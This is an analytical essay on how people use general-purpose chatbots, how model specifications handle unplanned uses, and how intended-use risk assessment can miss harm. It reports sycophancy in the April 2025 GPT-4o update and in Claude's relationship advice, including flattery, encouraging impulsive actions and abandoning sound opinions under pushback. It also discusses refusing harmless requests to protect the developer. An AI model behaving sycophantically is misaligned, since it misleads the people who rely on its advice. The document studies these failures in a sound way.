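Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans ask about health just as often. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers panel. Many Americans also struggle to pay for a doctor, but others may find it quicker or less embarrassing to ask ChatGPT. Cost does matter to some users. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, 27% said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The survey doesn't show whether they would have preferred those services to AI at the same price.

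The distinction affects how careful a developer has to be. Two users can send ChatGPT identical messages about a rash. The one who is about to see a doctor has someone to correct a bad answer, while the one who has no doctor may act on it.

Use is better evidence of what people want when it takes effort, as it did for the person who installed a terminal to do a tax return. People also have little reason to pretend in their own chats, whereas they may tell an interviewer that they want educational tools and then use the system for fan fiction. Still, the safest inference from usage is only that people found the system worth trying for a task, given their alternatives. To learn whether they would choose something better, a developer has to ask them or offer it.

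### Uses that the categories hide

A fixed list of topics can hide specific uses. Ruth Pell's question about her hives, for example, would probably count as "practical guidance" in OpenAI's study, along with questions about exercise and prayer.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured how much such a list conceals by classifying their conversations twice. They first used OpenAI's 24 topics and got results close to the company's own, with practical guidance at 28.8%, seeking information at 22.0% and writing at 21.5%. Then they let an algorithm sort each country's conversations into 500 small groups by meaning and merged these into between 36 and 53 topics. The two methods describe the same conversations, but the second revealed large differences between countries:

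| Country | Prominent use | Share of the country's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Translating between Urdu and English | 7.2% |
| Nigeria | Current affairs | 7.0% |
| Pakistan | Earning money online | 5.9% |
| India | Earning money online | 5.7% |
| Brazil | Self-reflection and emotional conversations | 5.5% |

Questions about religion also stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's fixed categories included translation but did not show which languages people needed. They were much worse at showing religion and online earning. The figures for online earning are probably too high for the population as a whole, because the researchers recruited people who already earned money online.

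In 2025, Anthropic released a list of 630 categories built from conversations, because a list of predefined tasks might miss some uses. The categories include household plumbing and battery charging.

Topic labels also don't show how much is at stake. Advice on removing a stain and advice on breaking a lease can both count as practical guidance. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as mostly a tool for everyday tasks, which is fair as a description of the topics, but the Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot found that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

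Conversations are also hard to classify because people combine purposes. One of the researchers in the four-country study read 100 conversations per country that the classifier had labelled as expressing emotions or reflections. Nearly all of them also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another asked during an exam period whether working only near deadlines was a bad habit. A classifier that assigns only one label must count each of these conversations as either emotional or practical.

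This makes the share of expressive use very uncertain. The classifier put roughly a fifth of conversations in that category by the end of the study. When a researcher checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations with that label deserved it, and the classifier had found 78% of those that did. If those rates held throughout, the true share would be

20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 9%

That is close to the 11% in OpenAI's study, although OpenAI counted messages and defined the category differently. The hand-checked sample had only 194 conversations, so 9% is a rough estimate, but the uncorrected figure is almost certainly too high.

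The reported growth is uncertain for the same reason. The expressive share of participants' conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. Participants may have become more open with ChatGPT, or they may have learned to give more background when asking for practical help, and the classifier mistook that background for expression.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

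Medical advice, emotional support and companionship can look like leading uses of AI in surveys but minor ones in logs. Both can be correct, because surveys usually count people and logs usually count messages or conversations. Suppose ten people each send a chatbot 100 messages a month, and seven of them each write five of those messages about feeling lonely. A survey would find that 70% of the people talked to the chatbot about loneliness, but only 3.5% of the messages in the log would be about it.

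Two independent studies from 2026 measured both for the same groups of people:

| Study and use | Share of people | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| *Bowling with ChatGPT*: health | 45% said they used it for medical advice | 10.1% of conversations |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT*: companionship | Nearly 70% in a month, by mid-2025 | 14.2% of exchanges over the whole period |
| Rutgers University: health | 49% had at least one such conversation | 10.2% of conversations were mainly about it |
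| Rutgers University: politics, government or law | 47% had at least one such conversation | 7.8% of conversations |

In every row, a use shared by roughly half of the people or more makes up no more than about a seventh of the activity. Companionship also seems to be concentrated among heavy users. It accounted for 14.2% of all exchanges in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, but only 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges even in mid-2025, after rising for a year. A few people with long companion conversations can raise the overall figure.

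However, the study's "companion" label covers any social or empathetic exchange. Role-play was the most common topic, at 43.3% of companion conversations, ahead of mental health at 24.3%. A participant who once played a detective with ChatGPT counts towards the 70%, so the figure does not mean that 70% of users rely on ChatGPT for friendship.

The same confusion arises with shopping. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a survey in which 57.5% of American adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Almost the same share had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them, and one person could report both. These are percentages of people, so they don't show how often conversations about products end in a sale.

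Neither kind of count measures how much a use matters to the person. A user may ask ChatGPT for 200 recipes in a year and ask only once whether to call an ambulance. Recipes would make up nearly all of her log, but the ambulance conversation may be the only one she remembers. In the broader of Rutgers' two analyses, emotional support made up 20% of health conversations, or about 4% of all conversations. For some users, these will have been their most important conversations of the year.

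Surveys have errors too. Some people are embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot, which would make surveys understate the use of chatbots for companionship. Results also depend on who responds. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage data and found that only 12% were women. Managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than management. If so, a log of tasks is a poor guide to who is using the system.

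The measure a developer needs depends on the decision. The share of messages is useful for planning computing capacity. A safety team needs the share of users to estimate how many people a dangerous fault could reach. It also needs to know what happens when the answer is wrong to decide how carefully to test a use. A team that tested uses in proportion to their share of messages would spend far too little time on the question about the ambulance.

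### Who chooses what to count

Developers publish most of these data and choose the categories, dates and comparisons. Anthropic concedes that studies by AI companies "often answer the lab’s questions", which may not be the ones outside researchers would ask. OpenAI presented its 2025 results as evidence that ChatGPT creates economic value and that access to AI should be a basic right. It had more reason to emphasise decision support at work than to measure how often people acted on bad medical advice.

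Both companies have begun to share more data. In October 2026, OpenAI released downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, described in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Researchers can compare these figures with other economic statistics, but they still have to accept OpenAI's labels. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that Signals also covers only individual plans, from the free version to Pro.

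The independent studies of 2026 suggest that the companies' main findings are sound. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted chats from four countries into OpenAI's topics and found much the same ranking of topics that OpenAI had found worldwide. Personal use was the majority in all four countries, at 55% to 64%. The researchers also used an OpenAI model to apply the labels, so they may have repeated some of the company's mistakes, which weakens this evidence. Their participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to hand over their chats, so people with something to hide would have been less likely to take part.

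Independent researchers also have to choose what to count. The Rutgers team found that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health and medicine. The figure was 22% when the team used a classifier to check every conversation for any kind of health question, including requests for emotional support.

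## How safety specifications can cover unplanned uses

Developers see usage data only after people have tried something new, so when they write a safety specification, they have to decide how the system should treat requests they haven't thought of.

OpenAI published the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on how Claude should behave, although some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world now publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

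A safety specification can list the uses it allows, list the ones it forbids, set rules of conduct for any use, or be revised when a new use appears. Specifications usually combine these methods, but each fails in a different way, which is easier to see with an example. Suppose Teresa, a programmer, pastes three months of text messages with her brother into a coding assistant and asks whether to stop lending him money. The company that made the assistant never planned for it to give family advice.

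### Listing the allowed uses

If the specification allows only programming, the assistant should refuse Teresa's question, however harmless it is. It should also refuse harmful requests that nobody foresaw, and the company has to test only the allowed uses. This tradeoff works well for a product with one purpose, such as a bank's help desk.

OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models restrict what the models do. In a hypothetical example from the first Model Spec, a business tells the model to tutor a pupil in algebra by giving hints but never the solution.

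Such limits are easier to get around than they look. Teresa could ask for a program that adds up the loans and repayments in the messages, which is a programming task, and then ask the assistant what the total means. Whoever writes the specification would have to decide what counts as programming, and the model would have to apply that decision to conversations that gradually change subject.

A list of permitted uses for a general-purpose system would also be enormous. In 2025 Anthropic needed 630 categories to describe what people already did with Claude, and a list that long would still leave out new uses. Refusals hide demand, so the company might never learn what users lost because of them. It may still prefer to refuse, since a refusal is unlikely to embarrass it. The goals of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

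### Listing the forbidden uses

If the specification contains only bans, the assistant answers Teresa, because nobody thought to ban advice about lending money to a brother. But the bans give it no guidance on how to answer. It might tell her that her brother is exploiting her, even though it has read only the messages she chose to paste.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec has a fairly small set of hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. Most of them are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Outside these rules, users and businesses have wide freedom. In the first version, OpenAI left them "all remaining power", so a use that nobody had listed was allowed. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company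 should get it without first having to defend the company's ethics.

This approach misses harmful uses that the rule-writers did not imagine. A rule against helping to poison people does not cover poisoning a neighbour's bees. Broader bans would cover more of these uses, but they would also block harmless requests. For example, a ban on explaining shoplifting would stop a shopkeeper from learning which methods to look out for, and OpenAI gave this question in 2024 as an example of one the model should answer. A thief could get the same answer by pretending to own a shop. That risk seems acceptable for shoplifting, whose methods are widely known, but not for building a bomb.

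### Setting rules of conduct

A safety specification can also include rules for how the system should behave, whatever people use it for. For example, the system should admit what it does not know, avoid flattery and check before doing anything irreversible. An assistant that followed these rules would answer Teresa, but would point out that it had seen only one set of messages and ask what she and her brother had agreed about repayment.

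OpenAI moved further in this direction in October 2026, when it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI did this because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people it affects. Both values would cover Teresa's brother, who is not in the conversation.

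A model can also go too far in guessing what people need. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that takes instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody "fully anticipated", while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI's compromise lets the model mention that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the model must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Similarly, the assistant may ask Teresa how she would feel if her brother could not pay his rent, but she decides whether to lend him the money.

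Anthropic relies on judgment more openly. It used to give Claude a list of separate principles, and now it also explains its reasons. When it introduced the current constitution, Anthropic argued that a model should be better at extending a rule to a new situation if it understands why the rule exists. In the constitution, Anthropic concedes that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder for outsiders to inspect and evaluate. It thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

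The main weakness of rules of conduct is vagueness. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Yuval Shany's article in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* finds that Claude's constitution consists mostly of broad standards. A standard covers situations that nobody listed, as the duty to drive carefully covers sheep on the road, but people can disagree about whether someone has met it. One reviewer could quote the text to argue that the assistant should have told Teresa the loans looked unwise, and another could quote it to argue that the assistant should have stayed neutral.

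Examples can make a standard more precise if they are well chosen. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases. OpenAI had said in March 2026 that a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write a response that others would recognise as clearly within the rules or outside them. It also argued that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the difficult decisions and people would have nothing definite to debate.

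OpenAI adopted five values without abandoning that argument. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Spec still has firm limits where people need protection, and that most of its other rules are defaults users can change. Mowshowitz thinks that the new version is much like the old one, and that it is still a set of rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution is more concerned with character. Anthropic also writes mainly for Claude, which has to apply the text to requests it doesn't list, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for people, who want to know whether a surprising response is a fault or intended.

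### Revising the text

A developer can also wait for new uses to appear and then write rules for them. Until then, Teresa would get whatever answer the existing specification and training produced. If thousands of people asked similar questions, the developer might notice, add a passage on money and families, and train the next model on it. Later users would benefit, but Teresa would already have acted on the answer she got.

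OpenAI revises the Spec often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added rules for agents in September 2025, after it had released one that could act on a user's behalf. Under these rules, an agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to and prefer steps it can reverse. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania, and on those who treat the model as a companion. In December, it added a section for users aged 13 to 17. Teenagers had presumably been using ChatGPT since its release three years earlier, under the general safety rules.

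Training adds a further delay. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour up to three months before its models show it, so some people will use a model that does not yet follow the text. A revision also cannot change downloaded copies of a model, such as the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, before it wrote the section on teenagers.

Revising the Spec more quickly could disrupt businesses that build products on the behaviour it describes, so OpenAI wants to keep it stable. It compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. The comparison is fair, but courts rule only when somebody brings a case, and someone who has received bad family advice from a chatbot may not know that it was bad. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore wait too long to fill the gaps.

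### Leaving room for the unexpected

Designers of ordinary software have faced a similar problem. Dix (2007), in *Designing for Appropriation*, argues that nobody can design for the unexpected, but that a designer can "design to allow the unexpected". He offers seven guidelines:

- Allow interpretation, by leaving some features without a fixed meaning, such as colour labels for files.
- Provide visibility, so that users can predict what their actions will do.
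- Expose intentions, so that users know why a restriction exists.
- Support users' tasks without controlling every step.
- Let users plug parts together and configure them.
- Encourage users to share what they have worked out.
- Learn from appropriation, by watching new uses and redesigning the product for them.

The guideline on intentions is the most useful for a safety specification. Dix imagines a work group with a slow login system, where one person logs in each morning and everyone else uses the same session. If the login is there for security, this may be fine as long as nobody leaves the machine unattended. If it is there to adapt the system to each user, sharing a session defeats the purpose. A rule against sharing that gave no reason would leave the group to guess what the login was for. Anthropic takes a similar approach when it explains its rules to Claude, though in that case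 both the model and the user have to understand the reason.

Dix has cooperative users in mind. A fraudster who knows why a rule exists may find it easier to get round.

Dix illustrates learning from appropriation with onCue, a desktop tool that suggested services for any text a user copied, such as a phone directory for a name. One enthusiast wanted to look up names that were not in any document, so he would open a blank file, type the name and copy it from there. The designers had not foreseen this, and they added a box for typing in the next release. His workaround did no harm, so they could take their time learning from it. A developer cannot wait in the same way when an AI system gives dangerous advice, because some people will have followed the advice by the time the pattern is clear.

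Dix accepts that users of safety-critical systems may need to operate them exactly as designed. Even then, he wants designers to explain the controls, because people bypass those they don't understand, as operators did at Chernobyl. Nobody can classify a whole general-purpose AI system as safety-critical or not, because the same model plans holidays and answers questions about infants' medicine. Its specification therefore has to be strict for some requests and relaxed for others. Dix's evidence is limited to two small examples from his own work, and he acknowledges that design principles are hard to validate.

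### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI learned that a good rule of conduct achieves little if nobody tests whether the model follows it. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

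Users' ratings were probably part of the cause. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

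Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer to Teresa at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77
flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer:

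frank: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in its GPT‑4o update, including one to the model's memory of past chats, had each looked beneficial on their own. Together, they seemed to have weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed its focus on short-term feedback and its failure to fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

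OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. The automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, not with ordinary users such as a person asking for advice about her marriage. Users in a small trial liked the new model, perhaps because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test and trial results instead, which it later said was "the wrong call".

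The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in every use, but OpenAI's tests reflected the uses it had in mind. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and admitted that at the time this "wasn't a primary focus".

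OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if users liked the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase and specific tests for sycophancy.

These promises address the fault directly, though outsiders can't easily check how often OpenAI has blocked a launch because of them. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. This should catch a rule that nobody is testing, but is less likely to catch one that fails only in a use the testers have not imagined. OpenAI acknowledges that some situations show up only at scale. Sycophancy has also persisted. On 29 October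 2026, the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### Personal guidance from Claude

A year after the GPT-4o update, Anthropic measured the same fault in personal guidance, the use that OpenAI had neglected. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job. It excluded requests for general information.

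Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Another classifier flagged conversations in which Claude was sycophantic, for example because it dropped a sound opinion when the user objected or praised an idea more than it deserved. It flagged 9% of all the guidance conversations, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

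Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. In the published figures, 12% of guidance conversations were about relationships and 25% of those were sycophantic, so about 3% of all guidance conversations were both. That is a third of the overall sycophancy rate of 9%. A team that looked only at the overall rate would not have known which subject to work on first.

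The researchers found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where nobody did. But more frequent pushback alone can't explain much of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, which was 25%. If pushback had the same effect in every subject, a pushback rate of 21% would produce sycophancy in only about 11% of these conversations (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%). Much of the rest may come from the other cause Anthropic suggests, that Claude hears only one side of the story. Pushback may also be more likely to make Claude sycophantic when the subject is a partner or a brother.

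To improve Claude, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in ways it had observed, such as by giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. This gave Claude practice applying a general standard of honesty to a particular use, without adding a rule for that use.

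Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model read part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This made it harder to change course, because Claude tries to be consistent. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other subjects. In one case, a user asked whether her texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when she objected, while Opus 4.7 told her that the texts were not clingy but that she had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

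The researchers caution that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between one model and the next. To find out, they would have needed a second version of Opus 4.7 trained without those data. The halved rate also comes from a deliberately difficult test, so it does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Claude models did most of the grading, and people checked a small sample, so an answer wrongly graded as balanced could pass both the training and the test.

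Even so, the study is a good model for handling an unplanned use. Anthropic found out how common the use was, where the system did badly, and whether the next version did better. It did not find out what happened to the people who took the advice, but it proposes follow-up interviews to learn this.

### Whether adapting to a use endorses it

A developer that trains a model to give better relationship advice can seem to endorse asking a chatbot about a marriage. Better answers may also attract people who would otherwise have talked to a friend. On this view, a responsible developer would state that the system is not for personal advice and make it decline such requests. The developer also has legal reasons to avoid endorsing a use, since it may want to rely on its usage policy in court or exclude the use in its terms of service under EU law.

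The objection is strongest where the developer profits from the use. A company that sells subscriptions gains when lonely people talk to its model every evening, and it can describe almost any feature built for them as a safety measure. The objection is also strong for rare and dangerous uses, which belong on the list of forbidden uses.

The case for refusing an untested use is weaker when the use is already common, as it was when farmers ran saws from their cars and as it is now with personal guidance. Refusing such requests would most harm people who have nowhere else to go. Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care, yet health was the largest subject in its study, and some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. If they are going to get an answer anyway, from Claude or from another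 company's model, it should be one that somebody has tested.

A developer can also adapt to a use in order to restrain it. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Spec for people who treat the model as a companion. The section doesn't seem to endorse this use, since it discourages language that could isolate these people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI gave the section the highest level of authority in the Spec, so neither a user nor a business could switch it off.

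A company endorses a use when it builds a product for it, as Anthropic did for office work with Cowork. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced versions of its models for healthcare software that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. According to Releasebot, OpenAI warns that the models do not replace professional judgment. The warning is sensible, but a company that sells a medical version of its model can no longer treat medical questions as an unplanned use.

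Nobody has measured how much a use grows when the answers become safer, so the concern that safer answers draw people in remains unresolved. A developer could test this by giving the improved model to some users before others, then comparing how often each group comes back for advice and whether they still talk to anyone else.

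## Whether intended use misleads risk assessment

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update reflected the uses the company had in mind. Other companies could easily make the same mistake, because assessors usually begin with what a product is for.

### Where intended use enters an assessment

Makers of medical devices have a detailed procedure for assessing risk, set out in the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually known as ISO 14971. The standard defines intended use as the use described in the manufacturer's own specifications, instructions and other information. This normally covers the illness, the patients, the part of the body, the person operating the device and the setting.

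In its guidance on the standard, ISO (2020) divides risk analysis into four steps. The manufacturer describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the features that affect safety, lists the ways the device could expose someone to a hazard, and estimates the risk of each. The list depends partly on the uses described in the first step, so the manufacturer may never assess the risks of a use it left out.

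The US standards agency, NIST, takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now updating. One of an organisation's first tasks under it is to document the system's intended purpose, its expected users and the settings in which they will use it. NIST also borrows ISO's definition of validation as confirming with evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

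AI developers adopted the idea through model cards, short documents that accompany a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. One section of each card lists the model's main intended uses and users. It also lists "out-of-scope" uses, much like the warning label on a toy. For example, a card might say that a model is for black-and-white images only. OpenAI gave a warning of this kind when it advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains.

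Large developers now publish longer documents, called system cards, with their main models. These mostly report test results, such as whether the model helps people make weapons or resists attempts to get round its safeguards. OpenAI published some of its 2025 results on mental health in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. Developers have therefore partly moved away from assessing risk by intended use, at least for the dangers they think most serious.

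### The argument and its arithmetic

The case against starting from intended use has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a system does depends on how people actually use it.
2. Assessors can't observe actual use before release, so they assess the intended use instead.
3. For a general-purpose AI system, intended use is a poor guide to actual use.
4. Assessments of general-purpose AI systems therefore miss harm.

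A formula makes the argument more precise. For each use u, let n be the number of people who use the system that way, p the chance that this harms someone, and s the severity of the harm. Then

expected harm = Σᵤ (nᵤ × pᵤ × sᵤ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every use. ISO also treats risk as a combination of probability and severity. Including the number of people makes it possible to compare a common use with a rare one.

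Suppose a system has 100 million users and every harm is equally severe. Ninety million people use it as planned, and one in a million of them is harmed. One million use it in a way nobody planned, and one in a thousand of them is harmed.

planned use: 90,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 90 harms
unplanned use: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 harms

If we exclude the other nine million users, an assessor who considered just the planned use would have covered 90% of the users but only about 8% of the harm.

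The risk can differ a thousandfold between two uses even if the system is equally accurate in both. ISO's guidance explains how a hazard can depend on a chain of events. In one example, the insulation on a wire cracks, a user switches the device on, and the user then opens the protective cover. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the user is exposed to a live wire.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose it makes a mistake for 5% of its users, whatever they ask. When programmers use it, their tests miss one in 500 of the mistakes, and one in 100 of the missed mistakes hurts somebody. When people ask about their symptoms, one in five of those who get bad advice acts on it without checking, and one in ten of those who act on it is hurt.

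programming: 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000
symptoms: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

A test of accuracy would give the same score for both uses, because the difference lies in what people do with the answers.

These numbers are invented, so they show only that a rare use can do most of the harm. If the unplanned use harmed fewer than 90 people in a million, it would do less damage than the planned one, and using a coding assistant to plan holidays may well be that safe.

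### ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would overcount them.

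ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder calculated that 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% about 560,000. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users. It does not seem to have published a newer percentage, but if 0.15% still held, about 1.5 million people a week would be showing signs of suicidal planning.

The percentages are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. If 150 of 100,000 users show these signs, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

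These figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users were presumably suicidal before they opened it, and it may have helped some by directing them to a crisis line. OpenAI's other figures don't supply p either. In its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's rules 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so we can't infer that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad answer. For real conversations, it estimated that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65%, but did not give the starting rate.

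Even a published rate would depend on whose judgement OpenAI used, because the clinicians who graded responses for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

The figures give some support to the argument against intended use. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide, but the company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies only in October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. By its own estimate, about as many people showed signs of heightened attachment as showed signs of suicidal planning, though the average severity of the two problems may differ a great deal.

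### Harm that belongs to no single use

Some harm doesn't come from any particular use of an AI system, so the premise that harm depends on actual use is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. If a million firms each use an AI system to draft routine reports, as its developer intended, they may together stop hiring the junior staff who used to write them, even though no single firm's use would look dangerous. The formula leaves out this harm because it calculates the harm from each use separately and then adds up the results.

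The objection to the formula is fair, but it doesn't make intended use a better starting point, because an assessor who examined only the drafting of reports would also miss the effect on hiring. The objection is more useful as a reminder that planned uses can be dangerous too, as riding a high-wheeler was.

### Whether foreseeable misuse is already covered

A device manufacturer could reply that competent assessors don't look only at intended use. ISO's standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The guidance includes deliberate use for a different medical purpose in this category. NIST tells organisations to expect widely deployed AI tools to be "reused, repurposed, and potentially misused regardless of intentions", and suggests reviewing "off-label" uses.

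AI developers have also tried to anticipate misuse for years. OpenAI listed several potential misuses of GPT-2 when it announced the model in 2019. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that this list apparently informed which uses OpenAI later prohibited for GPT-3.

An example in ISO's guidance shows how demanding the duty can be. A manufacturer makes a single-use device, expects some people to reuse it, and prints a warning. Tests show that users understand the warning but that some will probably ignore it. The manufacturer must still assess the risk of reuse, and may have to control it by some means other than instructions. Health systems adopted a product built on OpenAI's Whisper despite the company's clear warning about the model, and under ISO's approach a developer could not rely on such a warning alone.

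So the second premise is false of these standards. It may still be true of what assessors do, because they have to consider only what they can reasonably foresee. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device companies, says a manufacturer should foresee that a patient may share a single-use lancet, the small blade for drawing blood, with her family. But the institute says a manufacturer need not foresee that a surgeon will use a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental operations on tiny nerves.

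The institute suggests that an action counts as reasonably foreseeable once it has happened. By that test, OpenAI should have covered personal advice before the GPT-4o update, because people were already asking ChatGPT for it. The standard idea of foreseeable misuse would have been enough if OpenAI had applied it.

However, the same test would make almost everything in a developer's usage data foreseeable, from doing a tax return in a terminal to asking which beehive will swarm. A medical device company can keep up with a list of foreseeable misuses because people can misuse a scalpel in only a limited number of ways.

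### Whether anyone can test unlimited uses

There is good evidence that intended use is a poor guide to what people do with general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that people use these systems for so many tasks, often unanticipated ones, that it is hard to assure safety across all of them. The gap between intended and actual use may also widen after release, since OpenAI finds that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time.

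An assessor who stops relying on intended use still has to choose which uses to test, because nobody can test them all. Without a list to work from, she may test whichever uses are in the news.

NIST proposes limiting what the system can do. It contrasts an open-ended chatbot on the public internet, whose risks are hard to map, with one that gives prepared answers along a set path. If the risks are too difficult to map, an organisation may consider not deploying the system. This advice suits a bank's help desk, but applying it to ChatGPT would mean withdrawing a product that a billion people use.

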